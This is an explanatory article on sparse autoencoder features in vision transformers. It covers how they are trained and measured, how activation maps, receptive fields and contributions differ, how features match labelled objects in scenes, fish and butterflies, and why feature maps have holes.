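# Sparse autoencoder features in vision transformers: where they fire in an image, what they contribute, and how they connect across layers

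## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what does it mean to attribute an image to them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each entry a feature. In 2023, SAEs became popular for studying language models, and since 2024 researchers have applied them to vision transformers, a widely used type of image model. A feature in such a model might fire on damaged metal, or on anything that looks Brazilian.

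Attributing an image to features means working out which features were active on it, which pixels activated them, and how much each feature raised or lowered the model's output. These three measurements can give different results, but papers tend to draw them all as the same kind of coloured grid, so they need careful definitions.

### Inside a vision transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. In a language model, a token stands for a word or a piece of one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to images. Its model cuts the image into a grid of square patches, flattens each patch's pixels into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to produce one vector per patch, called a patch token. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches yields 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. The model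 adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each patch token to mark the patch's place in the grid. It also puts an extra vector, called the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any part of the image. After the last layer, the classifier takes only the class token as input.

In between lie the layers: 12 in the "Base" size, where each token is a vector of 768 numbers, and 24 in the "Large" size. (A name such as ViT-B/16 gives the size and the patch width.) Every layer has an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of weights over all the tokens in the image, and returns a weighted average of vectors derived from them. The MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron, processes each token on its own, through two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function in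 the middle. Neither block overwrites a token. Each adds its output to what was already there:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

LN rescales the vector before the block processes it. Every block adds to the running vector $z$, called the residual stream, which vision SAEs usually take as input.

The MLP blocks process each token separately, but attention can move information between any two tokens from the first layer on. A token that started as a patch of sky can therefore hold information about the bird next to it a few layers later. Its position in the grid shows where it started, but is only a loose guide to what it now holds.

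### Three ways to train one

The information in the tokens also depends on how the model was trained. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their vision transformer on photographs, with one label per photograph as the only guidance. A classifier takes the class token as input and gives each category a score, called a logit. Training raises the logit of the correct category.

OpenAI's CLIP learns from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairings and lowers it for the other N² − N possible pairings. To classify an image, CLIP encodes the class names as text and picks the name whose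 vector is closest to the image's. The output to be explained in CLIP is therefore usually the similarity between an image and a phrase.

DINO is trained without labels or captions. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a student network to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same photograph. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to produce from a fragment what the teacher produced from most of the scene. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. In the finished model, the attention of the class token traces the outlines of objects, although the training included no outlines. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that masks cut from DINO's attention score 45.9 for overlap with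 the true objects, compared with 27.3 for a supervised model.

However, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that patch tokens get worse over long training runs in models above roughly 300 million parameters. They added a training phase, Gram anchoring, to repair the tokens. Noisy patch tokens presumably also produce noisy feature maps, whichever SAE is used.

The features also depend on how the vision model was trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a CLIP feature that fires on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest feature they found in DINOv2 also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but images of lamps activated it most.

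### Why single neurons are hard to read

The 768 numbers in each token mostly don't stand for one thing each. *Zoom In*, an essay on an older image network called InceptionV1, describes a neuron (one number in a layer's output) that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesised to excite that neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than a subtle shape that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things like this are called "polysemantic". *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation to a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues, who found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

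The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds the idea of superposition, which is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If each feature is rare, few are active at once, so the slight overlaps between their directions cause little interference.

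Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the general condition that there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Because there are fewer neurons than features, some neurons must be polysemantic.

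How far this describes real networks is less settled. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their toy-model results generalise. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because nothing in the architecture ties features to the coordinate axes of the residual stream. Even a model with at least as many dimensions as features could store its features in directions that don't line up with those axes.

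### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of directions, it should be possible to recover the directions from enough examples. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces the approach to Olshausen and Field, who in 1996 treated signals as mixtures of unknown elements and solved for the elements. An SAE does the job with one pass through a small network. In the version that Stevens and colleagues use, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ of one token into a list of feature activations $f(x)$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

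$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, the vector that it adds back when it fires. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of all feature activations, which is lower when most of them are zero. $\lambda$ sets how much weight this sum gets relative to the reconstruction error.

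Later designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

- The ReLU SAE above has a known defect, shrinkage: its penalty weakens the activations that survive as well as removing the others.
- A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the k largest activations of each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that, at equal sparsity and equal reconstruction error, TopK disturbed a language model's predictions less than other activation functions did.
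- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so that a crowded patch can use more features than a plain one.
- JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest at full size. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it on the number of active features directly, which avoids shrinkage.
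- A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each prefix of the feature list has to reconstruct the input by itself, which favours general features at the front of the list.

None of these objectives measures whether a feature is meaningful to people, and a second training run can yield a different dictionary. Experiments have nevertheless found that the features tend to make sense to people. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports the broadest test for vision transformers. The researchers rated 640 visualisations per layer, a mix of SAE features and raw neurons, without knowing which was which. Both they and 16 outside participants judged the SAE features easier to interpret in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle of the network, where some features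 tracked things like the gap between two objects.

In 2024, Hugo Fry published an early example of an SAE trained on a vision transformer; Sukrut Rao and colleagues independently trained one on CLIP at around the same time. Fry used the class token of a large CLIP model and photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and put the features online to browse. An average of 26 features fired per image. Some were abstract, such as one for taxidermy and one for animals eating other animals. But most features in the dictionary fired very rarely and had no visible theme, so an SAE's best examples can be a poor guide to the rest of its features.

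### How much the features leave out

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the number of features active on one token. For reconstruction, papers usually report explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that $\hat{x}$ captures. A further check is to replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the running model and measure how much of the model's performance remains, on a scale from 0% (as bad as setting the activation to zero) to 100% (as good as the intact model).

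*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit, reports these figures for SAEs on Base-size CLIP and DINO models. The CLIP SAEs have dictionaries of 49,152 features. Each range below gives the lowest and highest values across layers.

| SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all tokens, ReLU | 604–2,068 | 90–99% | 96–136% |
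| CLIP, patch tokens, ReLU | 89–1,008 | 72–99% | 99–100% |
| CLIP, class token, ReLU | 314–935 | 65–96% | 84–100% |
| CLIP, class token, TopK | 64 | 84–96% | 100–103% |
| DINO, all tokens, ReLU | 507–1,105 | 90–99% | 98–100% |

These SAEs are much less sparse than those trained on language models. Joseph and colleagues quote an L0 of 12 to 74 active features per token for the language model GPT-2 Small. In CLIP's middle layers, an SAE can use some 2,000 features to describe a vector of 768 numbers. That is sparse relative to the dictionary, at about 4% of its features, but superposition depends on having far fewer active features than dimensions. Joseph and colleagues suggest that images may be denser than text, or that each token may hold more information because this CLIP model splits a picture into only about 50 tokens. They also suspect that training recipes borrowed from language models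 play a part. Forcing L0 down reduces how much variance the SAE explains. Among the SAEs for patch tokens, the one at layer 9 has 855 active features and explains 99% of the variance, while the one at layer 10, trained with a much heavier penalty, has 89 and explains 72%.

The last column makes the SAEs look somewhat better than they are. The intact CLIP model has a loss of 6.762 in this test, and zeroing a layer's residual stream raises it only to 6.908, the loss from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. The scale from 0% to 100% therefore covers a loss difference of just 0.146. DINO provides a more demanding test because its scale covers a difference of more than 5. Even there, a reconstruction at layer 2 that raises the loss from 1.885 to 2.006 counts as 97.7% recovered.

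Values above 100% mean that the model did better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. Fry had seen the same in CLIP. Joseph and colleagues suspect that the SAE removes noise. It is also plausible that an SAE trained on ImageNet discards directions that CLIP needs for other kinds of images, which would help only on ImageNet. Either way, an improved loss means that the SAE has changed the computation, which is a problem because it is meant to describe it.

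For attribution, the missing part needs a place in the accounts. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, write the activation as an exact sum,

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ its direction, $b$ a constant and $\varepsilon$ the reconstruction error. Whatever influence $\varepsilon$ has on the output belongs to no feature.

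### Pixel saliency, the older approach

Well before SAEs, researchers explained image models with pixel saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how important each pixel or patch is to the output. The methods differ in their definition of importance.

Gradient maps use the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. They take little compute, but the gradients are noisy in vision transformers. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its values in the two images. The resulting scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real image.

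Grad-CAM works on a feature map inside the network. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get one weight per channel, then adds up the channels with those weights. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) says such methods trade spatial resolution for semantic localisation, so the map is coarse but specific to a class.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back one layer at a time, using fixed rules designed to keep the total constant. AttnLRP extends these rules to attention blocks. TransMM, another method for transformers, multiplies each layer's attention weights by the gradient of the output, discards negative values, averages over the parallel attention heads and accumulates the results across layers into one matrix. The class token's row of that matrix holds a score for every patch.

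The methods often disagree, and there is no true map to check them against, so researchers commonly use insertion or deletion tests instead. An insertion test starts from a blank image, restores patches in order of claimed importance, and plots the model's output as they return. A good ranking restores the output early, so a larger area under the curve is better. A deletion test removes patches in the same order, and a smaller area is better. Both tests can be adapted to SAE features in two ways. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, restore image patches but track the activation of one SAE feature instead of the model's output. Dreyer and colleagues leave the image unchanged and insert or delete the features themselves. A known weakness of blanking patches is that a mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so some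 of the measured change may come from the unusual input.

### Four maps of one bird

With these pieces in place, the four quantities are easy to define. The *activation map* of a feature shows its activation at each patch token: where it fires. Its *effective receptive field*, or ERF, shows which input patches caused it to fire. Han and colleagues compute it by running an attribution method such as AttnLRP backwards from the feature's activation to the image. The *contribution* of a feature is the amount by which it moved the output. Dreyer and colleagues define it as the change in the output $y$ when the feature's activation drops to zero, and estimate it from the gradient:

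$$R_j = y - y\,\big|_{a_j = 0} \;\approx\; a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The *pixel saliency map* attributes the model's output directly to the pixels, without using features. The same method can produce an ERF when applied to a feature's activation instead of the model's output.

A hypothetical photograph shows a kingfisher on a branch above a river, and the model gives "kingfisher" a score of 4.4. Across many photographs, one SAE feature in a late layer fires on birds with long, straight bills. Five patches and some invented numbers are enough to show how the maps differ. The effective receptive field (ERF) here is for the feature's strongest firing, which is at the water patch.

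| Patch | Activation | ERF (share) | Contribution to "kingfisher" | Pixel saliency for "kingfisher" (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 2.0 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.15 |
| Head | 1.0 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.20 |
| Wing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Branch | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Water | 3.0 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

The feature's activation map peaks on the water beside the bird, but the ERF shows that the bird's bill and head account for 85% of the cause. Attention has carried the information from there to the water token, so a reader who saw only the activation map might mislabel the feature "ripples".

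The contribution column multiplies each activation by the gradient at that token, which is 0.10 at the bill, 0.05 at the head and −0.01 at the water. The feature fires most strongly at the water, but this slightly *lowers* the score because later layers make almost no use of that token. The feature's total contribution is +0.22, a twentieth the size of the score. Contributions are assigned to tokens rather than pixels, so the +0.20 in the bill row is for the bill token, which by a late layer also holds information from elsewhere in the picture.

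Half of the saliency map's weight is on the blue wing, where the bill feature does not fire. These results are consistent because the saliency map adds up the effects of all the features, including those that represent the plumage, along with whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

There would be no activation column for an SAE trained on the class token, like Fry's or those of Dreyer and colleagues. Each feature has one activation for the whole image and no position in the grid, so only something like an ERF can show which part of the image activated it.

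## Where in an image does a feature fire, and does that match real objects?

Researchers usually draw a feature's activation map by stretching the grid of patch activations over the photograph and brightening each patch in proportion to its activation (a soft mask). The map can't trace an outline in finer detail than the patch size, so any smoother edge in a figure comes from the drawing software.

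### From patches to a score for the whole image

A 14 × 14 map has 196 numbers, and a dictionary can have tens of thousands of features. To find the photographs that activate a feature most, or to rank the features within one photograph, researchers have to reduce each map to a single score. They usually take the maximum over the patches, the mean, or a count of the patches above some threshold. The choice can decide which feature comes out on top, as three invented features on a photograph of a ringed bird show:

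| Feature | Where it fires | Maximum | Mean | Patches above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg ring | 1 patch, at 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Feathers | 100 patches, at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 100 |
| Overcast light | all 196 patches, at 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The maximum suits small details, but one stray patch can produce a high score. The mean understates small details. The leg ring feature fires twelve times as strongly as the feather feature but still has the lowest mean. The count depends on the threshold, and an activation of 0.21 counts the same as one of 6. None of the three scores depends on where the patches are, so a hundred patches scattered across the photograph score the same as a hundred equally active patches in the shape of a bird.

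*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses a feature's maximum activation across an image's patches to search for small markings on butterfly wings. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean activation to choose example photographs for each feature, and the number of patches with activation above 0.2 to decide which features are active in an image.

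### PatchSAE and adapted CLIP

Lim and colleagues' SAE, PatchSAE, uses all 197 tokens from the output of the 11th of 12 layers in a CLIP ViT-B/16, while Fry's SAE used only the class token. PatchSAE has 49,152 features, of which about 149 fire on each token, compared with 25 in an SAE that Lim and colleagues trained on the class token alone.

The example maps look convincing, but the researchers judged them by eye and did not measure how well they fit the outlines of objects. In two photographs of hens with different backgrounds and styles, one feature fires on the hen in both, while others fire on something in only one, such as a net. Another feature fires where the word MILK appears, and several fire both on a written word and on pictures of what it names. However, the researchers could not identify a theme for many of the rarely active features.

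The PatchSAE paper tested whether the features matter for classification. Replacing layer 11's output with PatchSAE's reconstruction lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%. Switching off the features that fire most often on a given class lowered accuracy far more, whereas switching off random features made little difference until many were off.

The main purpose of PatchSAE was to find out what changes when CLIP is adapted to a new task. Lim and colleagues used MaPLe, an adaptation method that adds a few trainable tokens to CLIP's text and image encoders and leaves the original weights unchanged. An adapted model could improve by detecting things CLIP had missed, or by connecting what it already detected to the right classes. Because the original weights stay the same, the researchers could run one SAE on both versions and compare which features fired on the most patches in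 each class's images.

On most of the 11 datasets, the features hardly changed. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, MaPLe raised accuracy on the training classes from 56% to 88%. An average of 10.8 features per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 became highly active through it. When the researchers restricted both models to the same number of top features, MaPLe still classified more accurately. They conclude that adaptation mostly changes how existing features map to classes.

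EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, was the clearest exception. For each class, 6.9 features stayed highly active, 4.1 became highly active, and 0.5 no longer were, while accuracy rose from 43% to 73%. A dataset of textures fell in between, with 1.7 features per class becoming highly active.

This comparison relies on patch counts, so it would miss a feature moving from the petals to the background or doubling in strength on the same patches. The cut-offs for "high" and "low" came from the 50 and 100 most active features, which hides smaller shifts. An SAE trained on the original CLIP also has no feature for a direction that only the adapted model uses. This last problem may be minor, because the classification tests gave similar results with an SAE trained on an adapted model.

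### Scoring the maps against labelled scenes

Example maps can't show how often features match objects. To measure that, Beattie and colleagues used ADE20K, a collection of photographs of scenes in which every region has a label such as "person", "road" or "toilet". They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 100 million patch tokens from ImageNet photographs, taken from the last layer of DINOv3's Large model. ADE20K's labels played no part in the training. Afterwards, the researchers searched for the single feature that best predicted whether a patch belonged to each of 151 classes. They report three main scores:

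- **Average precision (AP)** tests the whole map. It starts by ranking all patches in the test photographs by how strongly the feature points to the class. At any depth in this ranking, precision is the share of patches so far that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's patches found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If a class has two patches and they rank first and third, precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, which gives an AP of 0.83. A random ranking scores roughly the share of all patches that belong to the class. The mean over all classes is called mAP.
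- **Purity** tests only the peaks. It is the share of a feature's 16 strongest patches that have the same label.
- **Coverage** is the share of classes for which some feature reaches an AP of at least 0.3.

The comparison included three older methods. K-means sorts patch tokens into clusters and represents each token by its cluster's centre. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the tokens vary most. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF) rebuilds tokens from non-negative amounts of learned directions, but doesn't force most of the amounts to zero. The unexplained variance in the table is for ImageNet.

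| Method (on DINOv3 unless stated) | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | mAP | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.508 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.288 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.298 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| ReLU SAE | 379 | 0.166 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka ReLU SAE | 6.5 | 0.591 | 0.319 | 0.808 | 0.405 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 64 | 0.207 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |
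| Matryoshka TopK SAE on Perception Encoder | 128 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.557 | 0.092 |

The SAEs clearly outperform the other methods on mAP and coverage. The ReLU SAE has more than twice the mAP of PCA, and the Matryoshka TopK SAE more than four times. Some of the lead over PCA may come from the number of candidates, since each class was matched to the best of 16,384 SAE features but only 256 PCA components. However, k-means also had 16,384 clusters and did worst.

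K-means has higher purity than the ReLU SAE (0.795 versus 0.748), although Beattie and colleagues say at one point that SAEs have better purity than the baselines. K-means probably scores higher because it has over a hundred clusters for every class in ADE20K. The patches nearest to a cluster centre tend to look alike, so purity is high, but each cluster contains only a small fraction of all the "person" patches. A feature can therefore have high purity, meaning that the patches where it fires most strongly match each other, even if its map covers little of the object.

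The same caution applies to the test in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which checks whether the patch where a feature fires most strongly lies on the matching object. A feature that fired on only one patch of a bus would pass.

Even the best SAE has a matching feature, meaning one with an AP of 0.3 or more, for only 87 of the 151 classes (a coverage of 0.576). An AP of 0.3 is a modest standard, because many of the patches that such a feature picks out can belong to something else.

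An SAE can still get a low AP when its features capture the object. The test allows only one feature per class, but a dictionary might divide people into faces, hands and trousers. A feature that detects faces extremely well could then get a low AP for "person", because it would find only a fraction of the person's patches. AP also falls when a map has gaps inside the object. Such gaps are common, and Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) attribute them partly to SAE training that treats neighbouring patches as unrelated, in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*.

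Unexplained variance is a poor guide to how well an SAE's features match real objects. The Matryoshka ReLU SAE fails to reproduce 59% of the variance in the activations, compared with 17% for the plain ReLU SAE, yet its features match ADE20K's classes better. An SAE chosen for accurate reconstruction may therefore be the wrong one for finding objects.

The last row of the table shows that the results depend heavily on the vision model. Perception Encoder is a model of similar size that learns from image-text pairs, as CLIP does. The SAE reconstructs its activations more accurately than DINOv3's, but mAP drops from 0.389 to 0.110, and coverage from 0.576 to 0.092. Beattie and colleagues suggest that training without text produces tokens that are easier to split into meaningful features. That is plausible, but comparing one model of each kind provides only weak evidence. The gap could also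 arise because DINOv3 had a training phase designed to clean up its patch tokens, or because Perception Encoder's best embeddings, as its developers have reported, are not at its output. Results from DINOv3 may not hold for CLIP, which many SAE papers study.

mAP also depends on the layer. With Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv3's Large model, it rose from 0.076 at layer 14 to 0.267 at layer 22 and 0.319 at layer 24, the final layer.

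### Fish, butterflies and insects

Beattie and colleagues repeated the test on FishVista, a set of fish photographs with ten labelled body parts. They trained a Matryoshka TopK SAE on 56,300 fish images and tested it on 4,600 others. The results were better than on ADE20K, with an mAP of 0.543 and features above the 0.3 threshold for seven of the ten parts. Examples include features for the head, dorsal fin and eye. Purity was lower, at 0.501. This may be because the dictionary has far more features than there are labelled parts, so many features track something else, such as scale texture, which crosses the boundaries between parts.

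Body parts that cover more patches had higher AP. Beattie and colleagues take this to mean that rare structures are harder for an SAE to learn, and suggest more data or targeted sampling. But part of the pattern comes from how AP works. A random ranking would score about 0.01 on a part that covers 1% of patches and about 0.3 on one that covers 30%, so the larger part would reach the coverage threshold by chance. Small parts may also share a patch with their surroundings. Whatever the cause, the low scores on small parts matter to users, because a biologist looking for an undescribed trait is often looking for something small or rare.

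Butterflies provided a test closer to that kind of search. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are two species whose local subspecies mimic each other so closely that biologists rely on subtle markings to tell them apart. The researchers trained SAEs on 24,800 *Heliconius* images, took each feature's maximum over the patches of an image, and ranked the features by how well this number separated a mimic pair:

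$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of the two subspecies. $U$ is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which counts the pairs of images, one from each subspecies, in which the image of a chosen subspecies has the higher activation. Selectivity is 1 if one subspecies always has the higher activation and about 0 if the order is random.

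In all three mimic pairs, the feature with the highest selectivity matched a marking that biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing. In each pair, 60–100% of the top five features matched such markings. One of the top *H. melpomene* images for a feature was a mislabelled *H. erato*. One expert, who was also a co-author, judged the matches, so an independent check would strengthen the result. Layer 22 worked better than layer 24, unlike in the ADE20K test, which suggests that the last layers lose some information about fine markings.

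Activation maps can also direct another model to part of an image. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, looked for features that fire more often on one species than on its genus as a whole. They drew boxes around the patches where those features fired and had a vision-language model describe the contents. This produced 80,000 descriptions of body parts for 19,000 images of insects and related animals. For one spider, the description was "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented." Three experts rated samples of the descriptions, but this tests the maps only indirectly, since the vision-language model can write a plausible description of a leg from a badly placed box.

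### What fires at each depth

ADE20K's labels are for things like beds and roads, so they don't help much in judging the early layers, where features respond to simpler patterns. The widest survey of those layers is in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which also reported the blind ratings of features and neurons. The researchers trained TopK SAEs throughout three Base-size models: a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. They then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, 6,600 in all, and cross-checked the labels. Their categories range from lines, colours and textures to objects and backgrounds, with separate categories for features that mix several meanings and features with no visible theme.

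Vision papers usually illustrate a feature with the photographs that activate it most. This works badly in early layers, where a feature may fire on just one patch of a photograph, so the survey also showed the patches. This difference in method may explain why the survey disagrees with Lim and colleagues, who found the top features in layer 2 of CLIP harder to interpret than those in later layers. They picked their example photographs by mean activation, and one patch with high activation barely affects the mean.

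Early features depend heavily on the patch grid. One feature in the first layer fires on L-shaped corners that are aligned with the grid, but not when the same corner is split across several patches. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels could therefore change which early features are active.

Halfway through the network, features respond to more than the contents of one patch. One feature fires on the foreheads of many kinds of animals, however different they look. Between the middle and the end, in the layers with the lower blind ratings, some features track abstract geometry, such as vanishing points. Features for objects and other high-level concepts become more common towards the end. This shift towards objects fits the rise in mAP across DINOv3's later layers, although the survey relied on human judgement and didn't compare its maps with object masks.

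For two kinds of features, the researchers did more than look at examples. The first were curve detectors, which are well known from older image networks. The researchers drew synthetic images of curves at different angles and with different amounts of bend, and recorded each feature's highest activation at each angle. Each curve detector in the second layer fired for a particular range of angles, and together they covered the full circle. This is stronger evidence than a set of matching photographs, because the researchers controlled what was in the image and could see at which angles each feature stopped firing.

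The second were position detectors, which fire at certain places in the grid regardless of what the picture shows. To find them, the researchers measured how much a patch's position reveals about whether a feature fires there:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p \log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

$T$ is the number of patches, $r_p$ is how often the feature fires at position $p$, and $r$ is how often it fires overall. $I$ is 0 if the feature fires equally often at every position. A feature that always fires in the left column of a 14 × 14 grid, and nowhere else, has an $I$ of about 0.26 with natural logarithms. The researchers counted a feature as a position detector if its $I$ was above 0.05. In early layers, position detectors respond to particular rows, columns or single patches, while in later layers their maps are more diffuse. Together, the position detectors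 cover the whole grid.

A position detector can be mistaken for an object detector when only one map is examined. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a feature that always fires in the centre of the frame can look like a dog detector on a photograph of a dog. Checking the same feature on pictures with the dog in a corner, or with no dog, would reveal the mistake. Averaging over patches also hides what position detectors do, although the same survey paper averages when it links features into circuits, to keep the circuits small.

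### Maps that don't outline an object

Some features have a clear meaning but would never match an object mask. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and measured which ones different tasks relied on. For classification, they found "Elsewhere" features, which fire everywhere in the picture *except* on the target object. These features carry information about the object, though a person who saw their maps might mistake them for background features. Features that helped to divide a picture into regions often fired along the borders of objects and not inside them. Others fired only on special tokens outside the patch grid and tracked properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

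For some features, even the position of the bright patches is unstable. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two overlapping crops from the same photograph, one patch apart, and ran CLIP on both. The pixels in the shared area are identical, so a feature that responds to local content should fire on the same part of the scene in each crop. For every feature, they measured how far the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other, and averaged this over the five photographs that activated the feature most. Most features moved little, but a distinct group jumped to other patches, and these mainly carried information about the whole image. Their maps can look as precise as any other, with a few bright patches on a dark grid, but a different crop would put those patches elsewhere. Han and colleagues similarly warn that looking at the strongest patches works only for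 features that are spatially localised.

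## Why do feature maps have holes and stray patches?

Some of the holes and stray patches come from SAE training, which treats each patch separately and so doesn't reward a feature for covering a whole object. The rest come from the vision model itself, because many transformers use a few background patches to store information about the whole image.

### A loss that ignores the layout

The training loss of a standard SAE is a sum over the $p$ patches of an image:

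$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \Big( \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x_i) \rVert_1 \Big)$$

No term in the sparse autoencoder's loss compares one patch with another. Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged, as long as each patch keeps its own activation and features. Shuffling only reorders the terms in the sum.

Take an invented image of four patches in a row: lawn, lawn, road, road. Suppose they contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the loss, which makes 1.0. If the order becomes lawn, road, lawn, road, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1, which is still 1.0. Now suppose that the dictionary has two lawn features, A and B, and that either one reconstructs a lawn patch equally well. The SAE could then describe the original image in two ways:

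| Description | Feature A | Feature B | Road feature | Loss | Squared differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lawn | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Split lawn | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 4 |

When the lawn is split, A's map has a hole where the second lawn patch should be, and B's map is a single isolated patch. Both descriptions have the same loss, so training doesn't favour the one that keeps the lawn whole. The last column would distinguish them, but a standard SAE doesn't use it.

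In statistical terms, minimising this loss means finding the most probable feature activations, assuming that patches get their features independently of each other. The same applies to TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. BatchTopK compares activations across a batch but doesn't use the patches' positions.

This doesn't explain the holes completely. Neighbouring lawn patches usually have similar activations, so even a standard SAE will tend to give them similar features. Holes probably appear where small differences between patches determine whether a feature fires. In a TopK SAE that keeps 16 features, a feature that ranks 16th on one patch and 17th on the next disappears from the second patch. Mencattini and colleagues point out that, when the number of active features is limited, a dictionary whose features mix several concepts can reconstruct activations better than one with a feature per concept.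 Features for pieces of an object may therefore help the SAE reconstruct activations more than a feature for the whole object would.

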